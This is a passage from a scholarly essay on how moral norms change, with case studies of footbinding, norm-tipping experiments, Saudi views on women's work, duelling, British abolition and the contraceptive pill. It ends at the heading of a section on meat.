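Before Mackie's article was in print, the anthropologist Hill Gates objected that the women she had interviewed almost never remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding. Gates and her colleague Laurel Bossen later developed a different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, which connects the custom to girls' work at home. Binding kept young girls sitting still so that they could spin and weave, and many families depended on selling what they made.

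In 2008, an eighty-year-old woman from Shaanxi told interviewers that her mother had bound her feet in a buckwheat field, saying they were too big and nobody would want her. Her mother then made her walk home and sit down to spin thread. Other families gave money or steamed bread for some of it. Her account fits both the explanation based on marriage prospects and the one based on the value of girls' work.

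The statistical evidence is harder to reconcile with Mackie's account. *Economic correlates of footbinding* analyses interviews with more than 7,600 elderly women from 12 inland provinces. Girls who made handicrafts for sale were more likely to have had bound feet, but the estimated difference was only 5% in Sichuan and 24% elsewhere, and a further check left the 24% figure uncertain. Women who had heard of a ban as girls were just as likely to have ever had their feet bound as those who had not. Many women recalled taking off their bindings to avoid a fine and putting them back on when the danger had passed. The study concludes that footbinding ended when railways, roads and dredged rivers brought in factory thread and cloth so cheap that homespun could not compete.

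A second study, *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012), questions the marriage motive. Two-thirds of the 7,314 rural women it covers did not marry into a wealthier household, and outside Sichuan, women with bound feet were generally no more likely to marry into one than other women. Of all the women interviewed, 99% married, although only 66% of those who married by 1949 had ever had bound feet.

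This does not quite refute Mackie. A convention can rest on a false belief that seems too risky to test, and about 36% of the women linked footbinding to marriage when asked why it was done. Many of those who married with natural feet may also have lived where the custom was already dying, and his model predicts that they would find husbands there. Still, if bound feet had been a strict condition of marriage in most places, the data would probably show some penalty for natural feet.

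The inland evidence also has gaps. It tests the effect of bans but not of pledges, and it relies on what daughters knew when their mothers decided. It includes few elite women and none of the coastal cities, where the societies were most active and the custom ended decades earlier. But factories were opening in those cities at the same time, so the two explanations are hard to separate there.

The two explanations can also be combined. Cheap factory thread would have lowered the value of binding, as the campaign does in the table, so fewer families would have been needed to tip the rest. *Some economics of foot binding* (2019) includes both motives in its model. It attributes the decline to binding giving girls a smaller advantage in the marriage market, as they gained more opportunities of their own, and to its higher cost in lost work.

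Gates agreed with Mackie that wherever footbinding ended, it ended quickly. But speed alone does not show that families were waiting for one another, because a collapse in the price of thread could have led each family to stop separately. A better test would be whether families that sold no thread stopped at the same time as neighbours who did. For now, the pledge societies are a plausible cause of the change among urban elites and a doubtful one in the inland villages.

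### How large a minority has to be

Researchers can rarely vary the number of dissenters in historical cases. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, did this online with 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face. The pair earned money if both typed the same name for it and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different one.

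In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other participants switched in all five. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A committed quarter of a group can win over the other three-quarters because people judge by their own recent experience. In the researchers' model, people remember about their last 12 partners and choose the name that would have worked best with them. If 15% of the group are committed to the new name, a given person has roughly a 0.07% chance of having met it in at least seven of those 12 rounds. If 25% are committed, the chance is about 1.4%, twenty times higher. Each person who switches makes the new name more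 common for everyone else, and above a certain point the switching sustains itself.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. It depends on how long people remember, among other things, and earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%. The experiment is stronger evidence that tipping points exist than of where one would lie in a dispute about divorce.

### What Saudi men believed about other men

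Kuran's mechanism requires a gap between what people think and what others believe they think. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured such a gap in Riyadh. In October 2017 they surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew half of the others in the room. Answering anonymously, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When the researchers offered a prize for the best guess at how many others had agreed, about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

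A random half of the men saw the true figure for their session. Every man could then choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Among those who had not seen the figure, 23% chose the service, and seeing it raised the share by 9 percentage points. The increase came entirely from men who had underestimated the support of others.

The researchers telephoned the men three to five months later. About 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the rest. About 6% said their wives had been interviewed for one, compared with 1% of the rest. The study was too small to establish whether more wives had found such jobs. These results come from the husbands' reports, and about a quarter of the men had dropped out, though apparently not in a way that favoured either group.

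In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 Saudi women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Of those who received no information, 18% chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women who first learned that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

The men might have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, the national survey asked some respondents only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones. Estimated support was still 80%. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found largely the same misjudgement among students in Riyadh, although the pattern differed for questions about the effects on family life. Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues (2026), in *Norms Behind Closed Doors*,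 found nearly universal support for working mothers among 1,732 couples in Bogotá, but the couples substantially underestimated other people's support.

These experiments show that learning what others think can change what a person does, which is one step in a cascade, but they do not show a whole society tipping. The gap in Saudi Arabia seems to have lasted for years. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a survey from 2010–2011 in which 77% of Saudi men already supported women working outside the home, but in early 2018 only 4% of the young husbands in their national sample had a wife who worked outside the home. Some of that difference must have other causes, since a man can think women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to do so.

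### Where the mechanism fails

Nobody in Centola's groups thought it was wrong to give a face a different name. The researchers did simulate people with a bias towards the established name and found that the minority needed to be only marginally larger. But the belief that divorce is a sin is stronger than a bias towards the familiar, and a person who holds it may refuse to accept divorce however many of her neighbours do. If 40% of a population would never accept divorce, acceptance cannot spread beyond the other 60%. The experiment also had no minority committed to keeping the established name.

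For the same reason, revealing private opinion helps reformers only when that opinion favours reform more than people suppose. If most people sincerely support a rule but wrongly believe that it is losing support, an accurate poll will strengthen the rule.

Mackie hoped that pledges could also end female genital cutting in Africa, including infibulation, in which the cutter removes much of a girl's external genitals and closes the wound except for a small opening. He saw signs of the same trap. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60% of the women wanted to abolish genital cutting, yet 66% planned to have it done to their daughters, so at least a quarter must have held both positions. In one Sudanese village, families switched from infibulation to a less severe form of cutting around 1969. This left a group of infibulated women unmarried while their younger sisters and cousins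 found husbands.

Laws, education and modernisation had not ended the practice by the time Mackie wrote, and in Sudan infibulation was spreading into new areas. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal, unaware of his article, had invented the pledge themselves. He reports that it succeeded unequivocally in the village of Malicounda and that nearby villages then devised their own. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the theory's author and covers only a few villages.

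Pledges against cutting are also harder to check than pledges against footbinding, because anyone could see whether a girl's feet were bound, but neighbours cannot easily tell whether a girl has been cut. Once most of a village has pledged, those who still believe in cutting have a reason to hide their views. This preference falsification can make the change look more complete than it is, just as Chinese families removed the bindings when inspectors came and replaced them afterwards.

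Outside pressure can strengthen a practice. When the British tried to prohibit genital cutting among the Kikuyu in Kenya, Jomo Kenyatta, later the country's first president, made the ban a rallying point for ethnic unity and nationalism. In most threshold models, each person who abandons a custom makes the next one more willing to do so, but the effect may be the reverse among people who see the custom as a mark of their own group and abandoning it as giving in to another group.

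## Moral revolutions: dissidents, honour and the comparison with science

In a threshold model, somebody has to act first, but the models don't specify who that person is or where her new outlook came from. Philosophers who write about moral revolutions mostly try to answer these questions, and many borrow their framework from the history of science.

### Paradigms in science and in morals

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that science does not grow by steady accumulation. Most of the time, the scientists in a field share a paradigm, a general way of seeing their subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the paradigm supplies them with puzzles, and Kuhn called the routine work of solving them normal science. A puzzle that nobody manages to solve becomes an anomaly. If anomalies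 pile up, the field enters a crisis and some scientists try out a rival paradigm. If enough of their colleagues adopt it, a revolution has taken place.

Kuhn's main example was astronomy. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could explain the odd movements of the planets only by adding epicycles, or circles upon circles. Copernicus put the sun at the centre, and astronomers came to accept his view over the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The meaning of "planet" changed from a star that wanders across the sky to a body like the Earth that orbits the sun. Kuhn called the old and new paradigms incommensurable, meaning that scientists have no common measure for judging between them because each paradigm brings its own standards.

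Kathryn Pyne Parsons applied this scheme to morality in 1974. Klenk and colleagues credit her with distinguishing moral reform, which happens within a moral paradigm, from moral revolution, in which an incompatible paradigm replaces the old one. Her main example was the women's movement in the nineteenth-century United States. *Moral change* (Heng 2024) describes a later paper on abortion, in which Parsons argued that talk of individual rights and obligations left out a woman's own question of what kind of life she wanted. Feminists who spoke of "a meaningful life" were therefore proposing a new paradigm, while others were looking for a better answer within the old one.

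In 1978 the philosophers Palmer and Schagrin objected that morality has no true counterpart to Kuhn's stages. Kuhn's scientists belong to small professional communities, train on the same textbook problems and largely agree on what would solve a new one. The public has no such training or agreement. Kuhn's idea of an anomaly is even harder to apply to morality. Astronomers may find a planet somewhere their theory didn't predict, but moral rules make no predictions, so it is unclear what could count as evidence against one or bring on a crisis.

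Pleasants defends the comparison in *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2018). According to Klenk and colleagues, he thinks that Palmer and Schagrin relied on an outdated and overly strict idea of normal science, and that they looked for the moral paradigm in the wrong place, among professional ethicists. Pleasants finds it in the everyday practice of ordinary people, who mostly agree without discussion on whom they may not hurt and what they owe to whom. Some of these shared judgements are so certain that even stating them sounds wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a businessman who remarks that he and his colleagues could of course have a rival killed, but should rule that out from the start. His colleagues agree, but are alarmed that he brought it up. Pleasants compares a moral revolution to a Gestalt switch, because people come to see the same treatment of the same victims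 differently, as when a drawing of a duck suddenly looks like a rabbit.

This reply works better for paradigms than for anomalies. Ordinary people may well share a moral outlook, but a society can watch people suffer under a rule for centuries and conclude that they deserve it. In Robert Baker's book *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019), which has the same title as Pleasants's article, the challenge comes from dissidents, who feel that something is wrong with the accepted morality and set out to change it. *Understanding Robert Baker*, an essay on the book, argues that Baker does not adequately explain what leads dissidents to act, and that scientists can measure progress in a way that moral revolutionaries cannot.

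### Illegitimate children in Britain and the United States

Baker sorts moral changes by whether anybody intended them and whether they replaced a paradigm or only some rules. The table places his examples.

| | Rules change, paradigm stays | Paradigm changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dissidents intend the change | Reform: illegitimacy in Britain | Revolution: gay rights |
| Nobody intends the change | Drift | Drift: illegitimacy in the United States |

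For a long time, people in both countries treated a birth outside marriage as proof of the mother's sin, and the child shared her disgrace. In Britain, families or officials often sent the mother to a workhouse or another institution and the child to an orphanage, and the law denied "bastards" the inheritance rights of other children. The First World War then killed many young men before they could marry the women pregnant with their children. The National Council for the Unmarried Mother and her Child campaigned for new laws and won state support for the children, penalties for fathers who did not pay, an end to sending the mothers to workhouses, and legitimacy for children whose parents later married.

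The campaigners presented the children as innocent victims of their parents' conduct. They did not dispute that the conduct was wrong, so Baker classes the change as a reform. In the United States, he says, there was no comparable campaign. Divorce became common, contraception became available, attitudes to sex outside marriage relaxed, and the public admired some children of unmarried mothers, such as Marilyn Monroe. The idea of legitimacy gradually lost its purpose because the ideal of female chastity behind it was fading. Baker thinks the American change was at first the more radical of the two. Nobody had planned it, but it was a revolution on a definition that does not require intention.

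Danaher questions these categories in *Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (2020), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He points out that Baker never defines a moral paradigm, so people can disagree about whether something is a paradigm or a rule. Baker treats gay rights as a revolution because campaigners replaced a paradigm of sexual deviance with one of individual freedom. But many campaigners argued that gay people were "born this way". They accepted the old assumption that natural conduct is good and disputed only what is natural, which would make them reformers. Freedom was also hardly a new paradigm in Britain or America, since John Locke defended it in the seventeenth century.

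Danaher also asks why hostility to illegitimate children could not be a paradigm in its own right. A society might pity unmarried mothers as victims of irresponsible men and still blame the children for their fathers' sins. In that society, a campaign to protect the children would attack a fundamental part of its morality.

This objection is less damaging to Baker's British case than to his account of gay rights. However we define a paradigm, the British campaign largely kept the existing ranking of values, because a person could support all its laws and still put chastity first. Supporters of gay rights could not keep the old ranking in the same way unless they relied wholly on the argument from nature. Whether a change is a reform or a revolution may therefore depend on which arguments persuaded people, and a single movement can contain both.

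"Drift" is a misleading word for the American case, because contraception and easier divorce pushed attitudes in one direction. Biologists use the word for change by chance, as when a small population loses an eye colour because certain people happened not to have children together. They contrast it with natural selection, which is also unintended but has a direction. Danaher suggests calling changes like the American one evolutionary.

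### How the duel became ridiculous

Kwame Anthony Appiah opens *The Honor Code* (2010) with the 1829 pistol duel between the Duke of Wellington, then British prime minister, and the Earl of Winchilsea, who had publicly accused him of dishonesty and refused to apologise. Wellington fired first and missed, and Winchilsea then fired into the air. Duelling was against the law and against Christian teaching, and if Wellington had killed the earl, he would have faced trial in the House of Lords and had to resign. Appiah asks why Wellington fought anyway.

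Appiah answers that Wellington was defending his honour as a gentleman. He told Big Think that honour is an entitlement to respect under some code. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *In Defence of Honour*, he calls it a system of demands separate from morality. People may know that law, religion and good sense are all against a duel and still feel unable to refuse one.

Appiah studied how duelling, footbinding and Atlantic slavery ended. In a passage in Crooked Timber's *How Moral Revolutions Happen (They Had A Nightmare)*, he says two things surprised him. People had known the arguments against each practice long before it ended, so new arguments cannot explain the timing. And in each case, something that people naturally called honour played a central part. On his theory, a practice that has survived centuries of criticism ends when people start to lose others' respect because of it.

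The historian David Brion Davis sets out Appiah's account of the duel in a 2011 review for The New York Review of Books. Duelling marked a man as a gentleman only while few men did it. In the early nineteenth century merchants, lawyers and doctors, whom the aristocracy looked down on, took up duelling to show that they were gentlemen too, which made the practice less useful to established gentlemen. Newspapers and wider literacy let ordinary people follow the quarrels of prominent men, and many readers laughed at them. Appiah concludes that it was "the increasing vulgarity of the duel that finally made its wickedness perspicuous". Some critics said that Wellington should have treated Winchilsea's insult with contempt, so refusing to fight was becoming the honourable choice.

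Davis accepts most of this history but not the conclusion that moral argument was irrelevant. He thinks the old arguments gained practical force because the class structure and public opinion had changed. He also complains that Appiah does not explain where the new kind of honour came from or how people dealt with insults afterwards. Ridicule did not end duelling straight away, since men were still dying in duels in England in 1852.

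The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell make a different criticism. They agree with Appiah about the part honour played, but he regards it as only an ally of morality, while they think it is a form of moral respect. It can help or hinder moral progress, and people can reason about it. Enlightenment critics of duelling, for example, argued that refusing a challenge took more courage than accepting one. If a gentleman respected courage and came to believe this, consistency gave him a reason to respect a man who refused. If this counts as moral reasoning, some of what Appiah credits to honour was due to argument. But that argument, too, was old by 1829, so Kumar and Campbell's view leaves open why it succeeded only then.

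A threshold model offers one explanation for the decline of duelling. A gentleman who refused a challenge lost standing only with people who still respected duels, so each person who began to laugh at duelling reduced the standing the next man would lose by refusing. On this reading, honour determines how much standing a dissenter loses, and something else, in this case a change in the class structure, has to reduce that loss.

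### Why Britain abolished slavery

Few people made a living from duels, but slavery was a large and profitable business. Traders took an estimated 12.5 million people from Africa to the Americas, and British traders were the leading buyers in the eighteenth century. A campaign against the trade began in Britain in the late 1780s. The House of Lords blocked a bill in 1792, but Parliament ended the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free some 800,000 people in the colonies. Most had to go on working without pay as "apprentices" until 1838.

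From the 1970s, Roger Anstey, Seymour Drescher and David Eltis found that the British slave economy was still expanding at the start of the nineteenth century, which is evidence against the obvious suspicion that abolition came because slavery no longer paid. Drescher called abolition "econocide", economic suicide for an important part of the economy. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, had argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the British Caribbean went into irreversible decline after the American War of Independence. In his account, planters depended on protective duties that made sugar dearer in Britain, and Britain had less and less reason to keep those duties as it moved towards free trade.

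The economic historian Barbara Solow defended Eric Williams in a 2012 exchange with Davis in The New York Review of Books. She cited research by David Beck Ryden, who found that London warehouses were full of sugar nobody would buy and that planters were begging Parliament for help. Davis replied that Ryden himself limits the decline to the late 1790s through 1807, and that Drescher had traced much of the surplus to the war with Napoleon. In 1806–1807, Britain supplied a larger share of the Atlantic market for sugar and coffee than ever before. Davis's argument is more convincing. A temporary glut might have weakened the planters' lobby at a crucial vote, but it does not show that Britain was giving up a dying industry.

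Solow also argues that many supporters of abolition came from the new industrial classes, who had no vote and wanted to show their strength. Abolition suited them because they could attack rich planters without looking like French revolutionaries. Economic change could therefore have contributed to abolition by creating a public that was able to organise, whether or not sugar was profitable.

Moral argument explains more here than Appiah allows. Davis points out that hardly anyone had protested against slavery for millennia. Aristotle, Augustine and Aquinas accepted it, and Locke defended liberty at home but slavery in the New World. Even the Quakers, who later pioneered abolition, were deeply involved in slaveholding and slave trading until 1758–1761. Many people in Britain first came across antislavery writing in the late eighteenth century, so the argument was new to most of the public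 even though philosophers had long known it.

Many people heard the argument against the slave trade and did nothing, including some who were horrified by it. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown compares them with people today who find it hard to live by their own values. Another historian, Thomas Haskell, suggested that such people did not know what practical steps to take. In his account, as wage labour and long-distance contracts spread, people grew used to the idea that their choices had effects far away, and could see how to do something about a distant wrong.

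The abolitionists showed how to organise a moral campaign. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes the pamphlets, sermons and images that spread across Britain within a few years, the petitions from local societies, and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. The abolitionists borrowed much of their method from British charities, which had already organised to reform prisons and care for abandoned infants, and from supporters of the radical politician John Wilkes, who had shown how to flood Parliament with petitions. Despite this organisation, a conservative reaction to the French Revolution stalled the movement for years.

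Honour helps to explain why so many people joined. During the American Revolution, each side used slavery to accuse the other of hypocrisy. Later, when Napoleon restored slavery in the French colonies, Britain could gain national honour by abolishing its slave trade while at war with him. Northern and Midland towns competed to send the earliest or largest petition. Appiah argues, most persuasively, that British workers came to feel that slavery dishonoured anyone who lived by manual labour. In the last months of the campaign, 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation. Kumar and Campbell use the workers' later protests against American slavery to support their own view, arguing that the workers already believed slavery was wrong and that consistency led them to see it as an insult to themselves as well. *Making Change*, a chapter on honour and social movements, argues that honour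 has this effect when a movement gives people an identity, such as "abolitionist", to live up to.

These explanations all concern people in Britain. A review in International Socialism objects that Appiah leaves out the revolts of the enslaved and the fear they caused. The enslaved people of Haiti revolted in 1791 and had destroyed slavery there by 1804, decades before Britain ended it in its own colonies. The historian James Walvin considers the enslaved the critical element in winning their own freedom, according to *Freedom*, a Publishers Weekly review of his book. Bennett and Dawkins report in *Planning for the Bicentenary of the Abolition of Slavery and African Emancipation* that 10,000 people joined an uprising in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, in August 1823, and that it strengthened the resolve of the British abolition movement. The historian Gelien Matthews adds in History Today's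 *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026) that abolitionists cited the revolts to justify their demands.

Enslaved people had resisted for as long as slavery had existed, so resistance alone cannot explain why Parliament acted when it did. But it may explain why British campaigners moved from attacking the trade to attacking slavery itself, and why keeping the colonies as they were came to look dangerous. Another contributor to History Today stresses that Britain used abolition as a pretext to police the seas and to annex the lands of African rulers who refused antislavery treaties. Those benefits came afterwards, so they are weak evidence of what Parliament wanted in 1807.

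Historians still dispute how much weight to give each of these causes. Most reject Eric Williams's claim of long-term decline, but the narrower argument about the years before 1807 continues. *Britain's Debt to Slavery* (Harvey and Draper, 2024) finds no consensus in a separate debate about how far slavery paid for British industry. Davis thinks the motives of the principal actors can't be proved, since nobody can obtain direct evidence of them.

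People also disagree about whether abolition was inevitable. Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that no lasting and successful campaign against slavery existed anywhere before the British one. If abolition had been inevitable, he argues, one would expect several independent movements over the centuries. Their absence is good evidence that people do not tend to become abolitionists just because they have had time to think about slavery. It is weaker evidence that abolitionism might easily have failed in eighteenth-century Britain, because industrial society also began only once, and abolitionism may have depended on it.

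### Moral ideas as weapons

In the introduction to *Ideology and Revolution*, Allen Buchanan (2025) says he thinks much of political morality comes from a perpetual struggle between "hierarchs", who hold power over others, and "resisters", who try to limit or overthrow that power. Both sides need allies, and moral ideas help to recruit them. Hierarchs spread beliefs that make their rule look right, while resisters invent concepts for criticising it. Each side adapts to the other. For instance, critics of power began with broad terms such as "tyranny" and later added more specific ones such as "exploitation".

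Unlike Karl Marx, Buchanan does not think that history follows laws or that improvement is certain, and in his theory the opposing sides need not be economic classes. He also thinks that Marx missed a problem on the resisters' side. A worker who considers only her own interests may leave the danger of revolution to others, since she will benefit from a victory whether or not she fought for it. A moral commitment can lead her to join without making that calculation. In a threshold model, such commitments would supply the people with thresholds of zero or one, who are needed for a revolution to start.

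This theory explains abolition well. Buchanan counts people who resist on behalf of others, so the enslaved rebels and the British petitioners can belong to one coalition. It fits the change in American attitudes to illegitimacy poorly, because nobody was deliberately resisting anything. Buchanan can accept this, because he claims to describe only one important cause of moral change among several. A greater difficulty is that he allows people to change sides, and to be hierarchs in one respect and resisters in another. This makes it easy to find a struggle between hierarchs and resisters in almost any dispute after the fact.

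Friedrich Nietzsche had already traced a moral revolution to a conflict between the powerful and the powerless in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). In ancient aristocracies, he argued, the strong called themselves "good", meaning noble, proud and powerful, and used "bad" to mean little more than common. He noted that the German word for bad, *schlecht*, once meant plain or simple. The weak hated the strong but could not take revenge by force, so they changed the values instead. They called the strong "evil" and themselves "good", and renamed their inability to retaliate forgiveness and their submission obedience. Nietzsche called this the slave revolt in morality. He attributed it to Jewish priests and then to Christianity, and believed it had taken two thousand years to win.

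Most changes of ranking move a value up or down, but in Nietzsche's story the whole order reverses, so that pride becomes a vice and meekness a virtue. His history is largely speculation, supported by word origins and few datable events. It also doesn't fit well with the best-documented revolt of actual slaves. The Haitian leader Toussaint Louverture demanded for his own people the liberty and equality that the French Revolution had already proclaimed, rather than praising weakness. Nietzsche's lasting contribution is the suggestion that people can adopt a morality because it serves them in a conflict, while sincerely believing that they adopted it because it is true.

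### One pattern or many

According to Klenk and colleagues, Cecilie Eriksen denies that one or a few recurring dynamics can explain moral revolutions in general. The treatment of illegitimate children supports her view, since a campaign changed it in Britain, while in the United States contraception and divorce caused much of the change without one. Eriksen does think that researchers can find out which causes are most likely to matter in a limited area, such as schools or legal systems. Her view fits the evidence better than Appiah's, but it gives less guidance because a theory that allows any cause is hard to disprove. Like Hämäläinen, she accepts that people can usually trace the causes of a major change only in hindsight.

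Philosophers have also drawn their examples mainly from changes they approve of. Baker's study of Nazi medical ethics, which he regards as a real but terrible moral revolution, is a rare exception. Studying mainly admired successes probably makes dissidents look more powerful than they are, because it leaves out those who failed.

Disagreement about how fast moral revolutions happen is partly disagreement about when they begin. Appiah defines a revolution as a large change in a short time, whereas Baker allows generations to pass between a new idea and a change in how a community behaves. Klenk and colleagues suggest that they can both be right if the preparation is slow and the change in behaviour is sudden, which is also the pattern expected from threshold models. But not every case ends suddenly. Eriksen and Hämäläinen count the change in women's position in Western societies as a revolution,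 and it has taken hundreds of years.

Baker and Eriksen's disagreement about intention is mostly about words. For Baker, a change nobody sought cannot be a revolution, just as a killing nobody intended cannot be murder. Eriksen also calls unintended changes revolutions. Baker's usage has the disadvantage that if two societies underwent the same radical change but only one sought it, only that one would have had a revolution.

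Incommensurability raises a more serious question, and writers use the word in different senses. Appiah means the puzzlement of people who look back and ask "What were we thinking?" The philosopher Philip Kitcher adds that the change may have been impossible to justify from the old point of view. Baker goes further and holds that the two sides use different concepts and standards of judgement, so that the old morality becomes unthinkable.

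Baker's version is hard to reconcile with abolition. Appiah himself says that the early critics of slavery, duelling and footbinding argued in terms that people in other times and cultures can understand. Danaher doubts that even scientific paradigms are wholly incommensurable, since rival astronomers could compare their theories for simplicity and accuracy, and he thinks common standards matter even more in morality. The quarrel between Britain and the American rebels supports his view. Each side could embarrass the other over slavery only because both already claimed to value liberty.

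## Technology and economic life as causes of moral change

Cheap factory thread may have ended footbinding in inland China, and contraception helped to remove the stigma of illegitimacy in the United States. In both cases, people's options or the consequences of their actions seem to have changed before their moral attitudes did. Philosophers call a change in moral beliefs or practices "technomoral" when a technology contributes to it.

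### From cheaper acts to different values

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) cites estimates that effective contraception cut the risk of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85% a year to under 5%. Where unmarried motherhood means disgrace, this can change whether a woman sleeps with her boyfriend, even if her values stay the same. If she weighs only the good of the relationship against the risk of disgrace, then without contraception she abstains if disgrace would be more than about 1.2 times as bad as the relationship is good (1 ÷ 0.85). With it, she abstains only if disgrace would be more than 20 times as bad (1 ÷ 0.05). A woman who thinks disgrace would be ten times as bad therefore abstains only if she has no contraception.

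Better contraception may eventually change a woman's values, or her daughter's. Parents who taught chastity mainly to protect their daughters have less reason to teach it. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) presents an economic model in which parents, churches and states put less effort into instilling sexual norms as contraception improves. People also see others break these norms without coming to harm, and those who still condemn such behaviour find that more of their friends engage in it.

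All this assumes that people held the rule at least partly because of its consequences. If someone thinks sex outside marriage is wrong in itself, making it safer gives her no reason to change her mind.

### Six mechanisms in three domains

Danaher and Sætra list six ways in which technology changes morality, and group them by whether they affect decisions, relationships or perception.

Two of the six ways technology can change morality involve decisions. A technology can add an option, as the mechanical ventilator did when it allowed doctors to keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working. This preserved organs for transplant, so doctors had to ask whether it was acceptable to keep someone alive for that purpose. Most ethicists concluded that it was, preferably with prior consent, and medicine adopted a new definition of death. A technology can also make an existing option more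 or less risky. Anonymous commenting made rudeness less risky, because the person insulted can't easily retaliate. Camera phones have made some acts riskier, so a girl in a strict religious community who could once break a rule among friends now has to consider that one of them might film her.

Technology also changes morality in three ways that concern relationships. Transport and telephones make new relationships possible, so a gay teenager in a conservative village can find friends and partners in a distant city. Technology also changes what people in an existing relationship expect of each other. Once people carried devices that received email, colleagues began to resent slow replies, and some countries have since restricted messages from employers outside working hours. Third, technology can shift power within a relationship. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that American car salesmen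 had routinely lied to customers and hurried them into buying. The salesmen became more honest when customers could compare prices online and end a negotiation by hanging up.

The last mechanism is a change in perception. Obstetric ultrasound gave parents a picture of the foetus as a separate being, and the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that it also turned the foetus into a possible patient about whom parents had to make choices.

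This list is more useful for finding effects than for predicting them. Danaher and Sætra do not rank the mechanisms or claim the list is complete, and the same device can have opposing effects. Cameras, for example, help a state watch its citizens but also help citizens record police violence. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to their article, adds that concepts shape a technology's moral effects. The ventilator affected organ donation as it did partly because people had the concept of brain death.

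### Pistols and the duel

Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, examine four cases of large moral change in which technology played some part. The first builds on Appiah's argument that duelling lost its honour once middle-class men took it up. Hopster and colleagues suggest that pistols made it possible for these men to duel. Until the eighteenth century, gentlemen mostly duelled with swords, which few other men owned or had trained to use. Pistols were easier to get and required much less skill.

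Pistols changed the duel in other ways too. Men rarely carried them, so somebody had to fetch them, and meanwhile tempers cooled and friends could step in. Early pistols were also so inaccurate that duels became less deadly. As pistols improved, duellists adjusted their rules to limit the effects, standing further apart and frowning on rifled barrels, which would have made the weapons more accurate.

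For pistols to discredit duelling, there also had to be a rising middle class that wanted gentlemanly status, an aristocracy that disliked sharing the practice with it, and a press that mocked both. Even then the causal claim is weak. Hopster and colleagues take most of their facts about weapons from the historian Robert Shoemaker, but he rejects the idea that middle-class duellists ended the practice. In his London records for 1660–1724 and 1775–1800, the great majority of duellists were gentlemen, although the share of other men did rise. He attributes the decline to a gentler ideal of masculine honour and the growing use of courts and newspapers to defend a reputation.

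### The contraceptive pill

The share of Americans who said that sex before marriage was "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% by the 2010s. Hopster and colleagues describe contraception, especially the pill, as an enabling technology for this change. By separating sex from reproduction, contraception removed a practical reason for confining sex to marriage. It also weakened the argument that homosexual acts are wrong because they cannot produce children.

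Moral aims had helped to produce the pill. The birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger wanted women to be able to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy, and in the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for some of the research. Individualism and women's growing employment also contributed to the change in sexual norms. Those norms had already loosened among the young in the 1920s, decades before the pill, though some scholars attribute that change to contraception too.

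Economists have tried to isolate the pill's effect. In *Social Change: The Sexual Revolution* (2010), Greenwood and Guner report that about 6% of unmarried American women had premarital sex in 1900, and three-quarters did a century later. Their model shows that steadily improving contraception could produce a rise of this kind, but because the model is built around contraception, it cannot rule out other causes.

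Better evidence comes from differences between American states. Unmarried women under 21 often could not get the pill without a parent's consent. In the late 1960s and early 1970s many states lowered the age of majority, mostly for reasons unrelated to contraception, and others let minors consent to medical care. For a few years, a woman of 19 could get the pill in some states but not in others. Goldin and Katz used these differences in *The Power of the Pill* (2002) and concluded that early access led college-educated women to marry later and enter professions such as law and medicine. The pill let a woman begin a long training without abstaining from sex or risking a pregnancy that would make her drop out. In *More Power to the Pill* (2006), Martha Bailey found that access before 21 made a first birth before 22 less likely and increased women's paid work. Bailey, Hershbein and Miller later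 estimated that the pill accounted for 10% of the narrowing of the American gender pay gap in the 1980s and 30% in the 1990s.

Caitlin Myers disputes part of this in *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017). She agrees that the pill probably encouraged sex before marriage, but finds little sign that it delayed marriage or motherhood. She attributes those delays to abortion, which became legal in many states at about the same time. The pill's effect on sexual behaviour is therefore better supported than its effect on when women married. If Myers is right, the results for careers are harder to interpret.

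These studies show that some women behaved differently when the pill became available to them, but none directly measures what people thought was right. The claim that this change in behaviour then changed moral beliefs rests mainly on timing and on models like the one in *From Shame to Game*.

The pill may also have unintentionally helped to reduce the stigma of births outside marriage. Danaher and Sætra report an argument by the economist Marina Adshade that as contraception made premarital sex acceptable, more unmarried people had sex, and some of them used no contraception or had it fail. On her account, births outside marriage then became more common and so less shameful.

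### Meat and its substitutes

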